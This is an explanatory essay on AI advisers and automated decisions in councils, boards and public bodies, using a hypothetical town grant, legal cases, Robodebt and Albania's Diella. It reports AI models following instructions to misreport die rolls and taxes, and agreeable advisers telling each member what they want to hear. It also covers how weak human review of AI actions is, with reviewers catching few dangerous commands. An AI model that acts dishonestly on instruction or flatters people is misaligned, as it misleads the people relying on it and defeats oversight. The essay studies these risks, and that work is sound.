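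These experiments most closely resemble the private route. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Suppose the council opposes the dock by four votes to three, and all four opponents have such a conversation the night before the vote. If the same rates applied and no supporters changed their minds, the chance that at least one opponent switched would be about 93 per cent with AI and 67 to 81 per cent with a human advocate. The council would probably approve the dock either way, but few clubs can send a skilled advocate to every councillor.

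The effect on a committee would probably be smaller. The participants were survey volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. Councillors hear opponents in the meeting and may have followed an issue for years. The AI advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the subject, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The researchers had also instructed the systems to persuade, whereas an AI adviser is normally instructed to inform. But a chief executive who controls the board's system could change those instructions without the directors noticing.

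When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for public opinion but much less so for a committee, because it may vote the next morning and be bound by the result for years. A standing committee also consults the same adviser every month, and the experiments did not test repeated conversations.

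### Slanted and agreeable advisers

An adviser can favour one side because of how its vendor trained it, as Park's comparison of the two Llama versions showed. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Their experiments show how far a model can move people towards an assigned position, but not how far an ordinary adviser with a mild political slant would move a committee, which could be much less.

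On a standing committee, even a small bias in an adviser's recommendations adds up. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 30 of 100 grant applications. If half its mistakes are undeserved awards and half are undeserved refusals, the total budget comes out roughly right. If all 30 are undeserved awards to sports clubs, the adviser is just as accurate, but the fund's money has shifted to sport. Members would struggle to see this at any single meeting, but they have a better chance than a one-off group of spotting it over a year if someone keeps a count.

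A private adviser may cause a different problem by agreeing with members as readily as Anthropic's shop agent did with its customers. Suppose each of the seven councillors asks about the dock in a way that reveals their view. The three supporters get good reasons for the grant, and the four opponents get good reasons against it. The vote is still four to three, but each side now has more arguments and believes that a neutral adviser agrees with it. That could make a compromise such as 1,200 dollars harder to reach.

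This is an inference, since none of the group experiments above tested an adviser that agreed with each member. But it fits research cited by Córdova and colleagues, in which people discount information that contradicts their first preference. An agreeable adviser would give them less of that information. A shared adviser cannot please everybody as easily, because both sides read the same answer, but it can still favour whoever wrote the question. A clerk could check for this by asking the question twice, once from each side, and comparing the recommendations.

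### How directors use AI

Company directors mostly use AI privately. The fullest original survey, *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026), had 777 usable responses from early 2026. Nearly three quarters of respondents had at least experimented with AI in their board work. Of those who described their uses, 43 per cent used it to draft messages, 40 per cent to read or summarise board papers, and about 20 per cent to assess risks. Just over half of respondents were comfortable with AI supporting decisions, but only 13 per cent were comfortable with AI making them.

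The respondents chose to take part, and 57 per cent used AI daily, so Lang and colleagues treat their adoption figures as an upper limit. Orgbrain, which sells board software with AI features, co-produced the survey. Among directors who named the tool they used, 91 per cent named ChatGPT. Directors who prepare separately may therefore be using much the same adviser, which would repeat the nine-member problem. But they may give it different papers and ask it different questions, which would make their mistakes less alike.

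American figures are higher. In a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82 per cent had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66 per cent in September 2025. According to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, about 45 per cent had used it to prepare for discussions or compare their company with others, and about 30 per cent to summarise board papers. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, put directors' use at 92 per cent. Two years earlier, interviews with more than 50 chairs and other senior directors found that very few used AI in their board duties, INSEAD Knowledge reports.

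In *How boards are using AI today*, Cooper and Morrison (2026) asked corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff, most of them at public companies, whether their directors used AI tools. The majority were unsure. A chair who doesn't know this either can't tell whether a unanimous board reached its view through separate judgements or by following the same AI recommendation.

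### The case for asking an AI adviser

Members of boards and councils rarely begin with independent judgements. Directors already share an adviser, management, which writes the board papers and usually wants them to approve its proposals. An AI system that reads the same papers critically can give members a second opinion. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it can raise the share of items on which members know enough to disagree.

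A director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal, and one chief executive has it play a hostile investor, according to Birchall. McEnteggart described a director she had known for years who had begun asking questions they would never have asked before. In the Norwegian survey, 56 per cent of users said AI left them better informed about complex issues, and 30 per cent said it helped them question others in meetings. These figures reflect users' own impressions. Better questions don't always lead to better decisions, but management does have to answer them.

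The benefit is probably greatest for members with no staff. A minister has officials to read a contract, while a part-time councillor or a charity trustee may have one evening for the whole agenda. An AI adviser can explain the accounts or point out that the builder's quote for the dock leaves out the cost of removing the old one. The councillor can check that against the quote in a few minutes, which is easier than judging a recommendation to award 1,200 dollars with no reasons given.

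## When the same system recommends and executes

An AI adviser can recommend 1,200 dollars for the dock, but the council must still vote and the finance officer must still make the transfer. If the town gives the same system access to its bank account, the system can make the payment within seconds of recommending it. The club no longer has to wait three weeks for somebody to come back from holiday, but fewer people have to agree to the payment.

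### What a second person adds

The finance officer is useful because she looks at different records from the grants officer, though she probably knows less about docks. She may notice that the account number belongs to somebody who left the club last year, or remember that the members meant to pay only after the club had raised its 600 dollars. A system that checks its own recommendation often consults the same records and repeats the same mistake.

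She can also refuse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and AI models refuse. Participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report die rolls on their behalf. A reported one earned one cent and a reported six earned six cents, so lying could earn more money. In another task, the agent declared income subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, and any income it left out was not taxed.

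Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 60 per cent of such instructions in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die task. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop the three newer models from cheating in the die task. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's message that flatly banned false reports. The ban has to name the particular form of cheating, so a council would need to anticipate each one.

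The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, and current ones may refuse more often. The human results still indicate what a council gives up. A finance officer who behaved like these participants would stop well over half of the plainly dishonest payments she was told to make.

### From advice to a report afterwards

Engineers have fine scales for how much a machine does alone. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites one with ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that makes every decision without human input. For office work, four stages cover most arrangements:

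| Stage | What the person does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Carries out the act, or decides not to | Nothing |
| Approval of each act | Accepts or rejects what the system is about to do | Nothing |
| Approval by exception | Decides only the cases that the software passes on | All the other acts go ahead |
| Report afterwards | Reads what the system has done | Every act has already happened |

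The biggest change comes with approval by exception, because from then on the system acts unless a person stops it. When the system only reports afterwards, a person can at most undo the damage. That may be easy for a wrongly filed letter but hard for a payment or a leaked document. Many people also never complain, as Australia found with Robodebt, its automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients.

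Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has moved along this scale within a few months. By default, it used to ask permission before changing a file or running a command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a setting that lets Claude make these decisions for the user, while safeguards monitor each action before it runs (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August Anthropic made this setting the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams.

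Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai who keeps three or four sessions running in auto mode and looks in when he needs to. For work that affects other teams, such as when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each item himself. Nearly everything a council's clerk does affects other people, so under Kai's rule someone would still need to approve most of it item by item.

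People can also supervise a system by interrupting it. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual steps than beginners but step in more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This suits a programming task that runs for forty minutes, but not a bank transfer, which is over before anyone can interrupt it.

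### Thirty-six seconds each

Suppose the town's system proposes 400 actions a day, including payments, letters and changes to file access. One officer has four hours to approve them, which gives her 36 seconds for each. To check a payment, she has to compare the application, the minutes and the bank details.

If a proper check takes five minutes, the share of actions she can check is

$$\frac{4 \times 60}{400 \times 5} = 0.12$$

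That is 48 actions out of 400. Checking them all would take more than 33 hours, so the town would need nine officers with four hours each. If it has only one officer, she can sign off on all 400, but in Aghion and Tirole's terms her *E* is at most 12 per cent.

Approval by exception can be safer than asking a reviewer to approve everything. Suppose eight of 400 actions are wrong, and she has four hours, enough to check 48 properly. If she picks the 48 at random, she will find about one of the errors on average. If software flags 48 suspicious actions that include six of the errors, she can find all six in the same time.

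The benefit of having software choose which actions a person reviews depends on how it chooses. If the system passes on only actions it scores as low-confidence, the reviewer will never see errors in the actions it scores highly. The system would then have agenda power over its own supervision. Using a separate program, or a rule such as "every payment to a new account", partly avoids this problem, although somebody has to think of the rule.

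### How often reviewers object

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless. Measuring how well people review requires showing them requests known to be bad.

Anthropic ran such a test, according to a blog post by the software company Hyrax. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. People stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. At the average rate in this test, the town's officer would catch about one of the eight wrong actions each day, and at the rate for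 long sessions she would catch one every two or three days.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can explain only part of it, since people missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. Shorter shifts would do little about two other possible causes. Some commands may be hard to judge, and people may rely too much on the machine's output (automation bias), as the groups that followed COMPAS's wrong predictions may have done.

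Users rejected plans much more often than single requests. A plan sets out what Claude intends to do before it starts, and users rejected 39 per cent of them. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve single requests by reflex. That may be right, but users can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

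Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for longer. Its figures also come from programmers, and a finance officer who has to defend her payments to an auditor might check more carefully. In the Scottish test of Consult, officials changed the tool's choice of themes for 40 per cent of answers, but they knew that they were evaluating it. Because these rates differ so much, an office can't assume that its own reviewers are careful and has to test them. The classifier's 89 per cent doesn't transfer easily to payments either, because an out-of-date account number looks much like any other and is harder to spot than a command that deletes a whole disk.

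### When a recommendation is legally the decision

Legal rights often attach to a decision and not to the advice behind it, so an organisation could avoid them by having software settle the matter and another party announce the result. The leading case on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. It gave the Court of Justice of the European Union its first chance to interpret the EU's rule on automated decisions (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

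SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and others. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

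Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The court therefore treated producing the score as a decision in itself, because the lender drew "strongly" on it.

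The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. OQ would then be unable to get the explanation she was entitled to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court avoided this by placing the legal duties on whoever held real authority, even if someone else held formal authority.

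After the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the scoring relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner quickly saw that the ruling was relevant to AI systems, which often help prepare decisions much as credit agencies do.

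The rowing club couldn't use Article 22 of the GDPR, because it protects only human beings. Someone who applied to the town for a hardship payment could, if the town were in the EU, but it would be difficult to show how strongly the officers rely on the AI system's advice. If they follow 97 per cent of its recommendations, they may be copying them, or they may have read each file and agreed. A court would need to know how long they spent on each case, what information they had and what they did when the system was wrong.

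### The duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include AI for judging who qualifies for essential public benefits, but probably not AI for choosing between docks.

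Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6 per cent of errors, the rate in Anthropic's test, two would together catch only about 25 per cent. They would catch fewer if each assumed that the other had looked properly.

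*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that Article 14 puts too much weight on the provider and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, the provider can give the town's officer a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, but the town decided that she should handle 400 actions in four hours.

Compliance is also hard to test. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but finding out whether the officer would ever press it requires a different kind of test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle oversight requirements. It adds that countries including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce vaguer duties of human involvement.

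The duty has not yet taken effect. It was due in August 2026, but amendments to the Act postponed it to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The amendments did not change the article's wording.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result. An officer who clicks "approve" after half a minute without opening the file might not count as meaningfully involved. The Act also relaxes the rule on solely automated decisions, broadly allowing them as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data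 such as health records.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a smaller relaxation of Article 22 of the GDPR. It would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision instead. This would make automated decisions easier to justify, but would not by itself change the SCHUFA test for what counts as one.

### One wrong payment

Suppose the town's system proposes to send the 1,200 dollars to the rowing club's former treasurer, because an old form still gives his account number. The finance officer has approved 350 actions that day and approves this one after half a minute. The system makes the transfer, and the former treasurer spends the money.

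Perhaps nobody is to blame. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the facts and being able to choose freely. Someone who runs an ordinary machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for what it does, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. But if a machine keeps learning in use, neither of them can predict its behaviour. A responsibility gap opens when nobody has enough control over what the machine did to be responsible for it. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting.

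In the town's case, the vendor could not have known about the old form. The officer could have clicked "reject", but she didn't know the account was wrong, so on this argument she has little or no responsibility. Matthias considers having a human expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for his example of a system that diagnoses cancer where no pathologist is available, because if an expert checked every result, nobody would need the machine. The town has a similar problem, because it bought the system to avoid paying for nine officers.

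The argument is less convincing about the town as a whole. Anyone could predict that a system proposing 400 actions a day would sometimes use an old account number, even if nobody could predict this particular payment. Unlike the lift, many language models also don't learn while in use. The mistake came from a form that nobody had removed from the files, which is an ordinary failure of record-keeping.

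Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) starts from the opposite difficulty, that too many people contributed. Bovens later applied this problem of many hands to accountability. Thompson thinks that blaming either the person at the top or the whole organisation distorts what responsibility means, and he looks for each person's own share. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson explains that people are responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examines the excuses officials tend to offer.

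The officer might say that any colleague would have approved the payment too. Thompson rejects this excuse because if it worked for her, it would work for each of her colleagues, and nobody would be responsible. She might say that she didn't know, which excuses her only if her ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Or she might say that she had no choice. Officials who say this usually mean that somebody else set their options. Hers were to approve quickly or leave most of the day's work undone, and that constraint reduces her share of the blame but doesn't remove it.

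The finance director who gave one officer 400 approvals a day has a weaker excuse. In Thompson's view, failing to foresee the old form doesn't excuse her, because she should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Half a dozen people contributed to "a wrong payment", but only the director gave an officer 36 seconds per action.

Thompson's method therefore identifies someone to blame where Matthias sees a responsibility gap. Thompson acknowledges that the method is limited, because the harm an organisation does can be greater than all the individual faults put together. If the same outdated forms misdirect 5,000 payments before anyone notices, the director's mistake is no worse than when they misdirected one.

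Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology.

Her best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known about problems with clogged filters and kept the plant running. Yet a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later attributed the accident mainly to human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident.

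In the town, the log would show the officer's name, the time and the word "approved". Nobody would notice that this was her 351st approval of the day unless they thought to check. The vendor and the director could both truthfully say that a person had authorised the payment.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes. Her few famous accidents can't show how often people are blamed unfairly, and experiments support her only in part. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both had, people blamed the machine less. Both made mistakes in the town's case, where the system chose the wrong account and the officer missed it, but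 people may judge an office error differently from a fatal crash.

Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same payment. Perhaps the officer deserves little blame and gets most of it anyway.

### Accepting the risk in advance

One reply to Matthias is that whoever uses a system accepts its risks. He says this himself about ordinary machines, and it is hard to see why unpredictable ones should be different. A town that knows it can't predict what its system will do has had fair warning, and it keeps the money it saves on staff. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly when Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer.

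On this view, the town owes the club 1,200 dollars even if nobody behaved badly. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. It is easy to say who should compensate the club, though there may be no answer to who deserves blame. Thompson likewise holds that an organisation can pay compensation or a fine whether or not philosophers count it as a moral agent.

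But if the town just pays, the cost falls on its taxpayers, and nobody who set up the system has much reason to change it. Thompson proposes deciding beforehand which people will answer for how the work is organised. Their job is to watch for faults in the structure and correct them or recommend changes. If something goes wrong, a forum can ask whether they did that job, even if nobody can work out who caused the harm.

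The town could make one named person responsible for knowing the system's error rate, testing the reviewers with planted mistakes, and cutting the number of actions when they miss too many. After the wrong payment, the council would ask her for the test results. That would make her accountable to the council in Bovens's sense, even if nobody could have predicted the payment.

The town risks naming somebody without giving her the power to reduce the workload or switch the system off. She would then be another crumple zone, blamed for failures she couldn't prevent. Thompson asks that such people be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these conditions conflict, because those who know an organisation best tend to depend on it. A small town may find that the only person who understands the system well works for the company that sells it.

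### Instructions that leave out the details

The person who gives the instructions can also avoid knowing too much. Köbis and colleagues tested this with the die-roll task, in one study with 597 participants and another with 801. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. When they had to write rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, about 50 per cent were. Of those who only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

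The dial let people profit from false reports without writing any themselves. A council could do something similar if it told its system to cut grant spending by a tenth and never asked which applications the system had rejected. Under Thompson's test, this ignorance is no excuse, because the council arranged it. But that would be hard to prove, since the only written instruction would be a respectable spending target.

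Most AI clerks take written instructions, and the results for written instructions were less alarming. When participants wrote to their agent in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, by their own account. In the die task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In the tax task the difference was small. Participants intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and people to declare 85.0 per cent. How vague participants could be in their instructions made far more difference than whether the agent was a machine or a person.

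These lies were small and told for small sums, and delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. People have to commit to a strategy before the game starts, which may help them cooperate. A council that writes its grant rules before it sees the applicants' names might benefit too.

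## Who answers in public bodies

When a law gives someone a public power, they must normally use it themselves. *Allingham v Minister of Agriculture and Fisheries* (1948) concerned an English wartime committee that could order farmers to grow particular crops. The committee decided that one farm should grow eight acres of sugar beet and left its executive officer to choose the field. The court held the order invalid because the committee had no right to delegate that choice, even to an officer who may well have known the fields better.

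Councils couldn't work if this rule had no exceptions, so statutes relax it. In England, the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council hand most of its functions to a committee, an officer or another council. Software isn't on the list. A council could therefore authorise its grants officer to decide on the dock, and she could consult an AI adviser, but the council couldn't authorise the adviser to decide.

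She would also have to do more than repeat the advice. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister's policy was to allow this only if the agriculture minister didn't object. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the housing minister had kept formal authority but given away real authority. An officer whose rule is to refuse whatever the AI adviser marks "refuse" would be open to the same challenge.

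### Acting in the minister's name

Ministers have more freedom than councils to let officials decide for them. The leading case is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a senior civil servant signed a notice requisitioning a company's factory during the Second World War. The company objected that the people who legally held the power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all personally. Officials therefore act for them, and "the decision of such an official is, of course, the decision of the minister".

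Under the Carltona principle, the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do in the minister's name. Greene added that a minister who gave an important matter to somebody too junior would also have to answer for that choice.

Some powers are too serious for an office-holder to leave to others. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed two convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, but the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider such orders personally.

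Part of Greene's reasoning applies fairly well to software. A minister can't read every benefit claim, whether officials or software process them, and can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad system just as for choosing an unsuitable official. If political responsibility were all that mattered, an AI clerk could perhaps act in the minister's name.

But the official in *Carltona* also had to consider whether the state needed the factory. They could warn the minister beforehand if the plan was unlawful, and could later explain their reasoning to a court or face discipline for doing the job badly. An AI system can't answer for its work in these ways.

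Parliament has sometimes settled by statute whether a computer can make an official decision. The Social Security Act 1998 allows either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make benefit decisions. That makes it easy to attribute the decision to the minister and gives the computer a human supervisor, though the supervisor may know nothing about a claim the computer refuses. Parliament may have doubted that the Carltona principle covered computers, or may only have wanted to avoid a dispute about it.

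### A letter without a decision

Australia's Federal Court had to decide the legal effect of a computer-produced letter in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed a large amount of tax and interest for paying late. In December 2014 the tax office wrote that it would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars if he paid by the end of January, and that this figure included interest. He paid on time. The office then told him that he still owed interest and that it had sent the letter in error.

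An official had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the software had generated the text. He had not checked the letter before it went out. Pintarich argued that the office had decided to waive the rest of the interest and couldn't reverse that decision.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, a two-to-one majority, disagreed. They held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it by an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the official had never concluded that the office should waive the interest. Legally, the office had therefore not decided to waive it and could still pursue Pintarich for what he owed.

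Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the legal idea of a decision had to change because "technology has altered how decisions are in fact made". Someone with authority to deal with the debt had used the office's system to send a letter in the office's name. Kerr would have judged whether this was a decision by what the recipient could see. Otherwise an agency could disown a letter by showing that nobody had thought about it, which the recipient cannot check before relying on the letter.

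The majority's position has some force, because Parliament gave the power to waive interest to the tax commissioner, and public money shouldn't be lost because a template was badly worded. If the same error had gone into 10,000 letters, Kerr's approach could have been very expensive. But the majority's approach puts the cost of the mistake on the taxpayer, who could do less than anyone to prevent it. Australia has a discretionary scheme that can compensate people for defective administration. That would be a more sensible way to divide the loss, but nobody has a right to a payment under it.

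Suppose the council votes to give the rowing club 1,200 dollars, and its AI clerk sends a letter awarding 1,800. If a court followed *Pintarich*, the club could not treat the letter as a decision to pay the extra 600 dollars, even if it had already ordered the timber. The club might have other claims, but Australian courts are reluctant to hold public bodies to promises they had no power to make.

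The majority's reasoning can also weaken an agency's position. If nobody considered a refusal, the refusal may not be a decision either, and the applicant might argue that the agency still has to deal with the request. But Australia's main statute on judicial review mostly concerns "decisions", so the applicant might first have to argue about whether there is one to review. Other routes to court exist, but a person without a lawyer may not find them.

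Several Australian statutes treat a computer's output as a human decision. Under social security law, the head of the department may arrange for a program to make decisions, which then count as the head's own. This gives the citizen a decision to appeal and a person to name in the appeal, though that person has usually never seen the case.

### Robodebt

In *Pintarich* the tax office disowned a letter that favoured the citizen, but under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government enforced calculations that harmed citizens. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared while on benefits.

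Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her 26,000 dollars over the whole year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully declared nothing. The scheme treated the difference as a sign of overpayment and sent her a letter asking her to explain it. If she couldn't produce old payslips, or never received the letter, the scheme could use the average to calculate a debt and demand the money.

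According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million. Staff had checked such mismatches by hand, often by asking employers for records, and the scheme moved most of that work to the recipients.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It rejected the arguments that the computer was at fault and that too many people had been involved for any of them to answer for the outcome. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging needed a change in the law. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet without making the necessary inquiries and allowed cabinet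 to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department operating the scheme, did nothing of substance when she learned of information that exposed the scheme's illegality.

Thompson recommends identifying each person's share of responsibility. Here that took a commission with power to compel witnesses and documents, and its findings came years after the first debts. The consequences for individuals were modest, and taxpayers paid most of the compensation. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

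Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and published rules that experts could examine. She also recommended a body to monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, but the consultation did not itself change the law. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies how they use software in decisions that significantly affect people.

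### Albania's virtual minister

Albania went further than any of these agencies by giving software the title of minister. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it on Microsoft and OpenAI models, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. By September, Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the Albanian Government's profile.

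On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as the member of his new cabinet responsible for overseeing all public procurement (bne IntelliNews, *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, 2025). Procurement is the state's buying of goods and services, mostly through tenders in which companies compete for a contract. GovInsider reported that Diella would eventually handle all procurement decisions. Corruption in tenders is a serious problem in Albania, and Rama argued that technology has no friends to favour and cannot be intimidated by reprisals.

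Rama has also described a much smaller job for Diella. In remarks reported by Digi24, he said his government was using it to process data and provide answers quickly, not giving it responsibility for governing or for final decisions. Under that description, officials would still choose the winner of a tender. But Diella could have considerable real authority if it sorted the bids and the officials read only those near the top.

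DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) described Diella as officially a cabinet minister, but without a body, signature or passport. Albania's opposition Democratic Party asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and suggested the programmer.

Two presidential decrees of 12 and 15 September made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, as Radio Nacional reported in *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government.

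When parliament met to approve the cabinet, the avatar appeared in a recorded video and promised decisions free of favouritism. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament and that the opposition boycotted the vote.

### Assistants for members of parliament

In late October 2025, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for each of his Socialist Party's members of parliament, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025). The assistants would follow sittings, take notes and prepare proposals, according to Ukranews' *In Albania, "virtual minister" Diella will "give birth" to 83 AI assistants*. A member who went for coffee during a debate could ask what had happened and whether anyone had mentioned them.

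This could save members time, and most parliaments already give them some human staff. But parliament is also one of the bodies Rama must answer to. If members learned about a debate on procurement from an assistant supplied through his project, the executive would have some influence over what its overseers knew. The risk depends on who writes the assistants' instructions and whether members could easily check the notes against a recording. Since the plan covered only the governing party, opposition members would at least have other sources.

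### The agency behind the minister

SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, began investigating AKSHI within months of the appointment. It put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect that the agency's managers took bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group that won contracts worth tens of millions of euros.

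Gerond Meçe, a technology entrepreneur, had complained about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. He says that in August 2025 men seized him and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints (*OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project). Prosecutors suspect that the same criminal group arranged the kidnapping.

The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. Prosecutors had charged the two managers, but by August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted. In September, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, an EFE news agency report in Uruguay's El País, added that there was no sign of anyone using Diella itself to commit irregularities.

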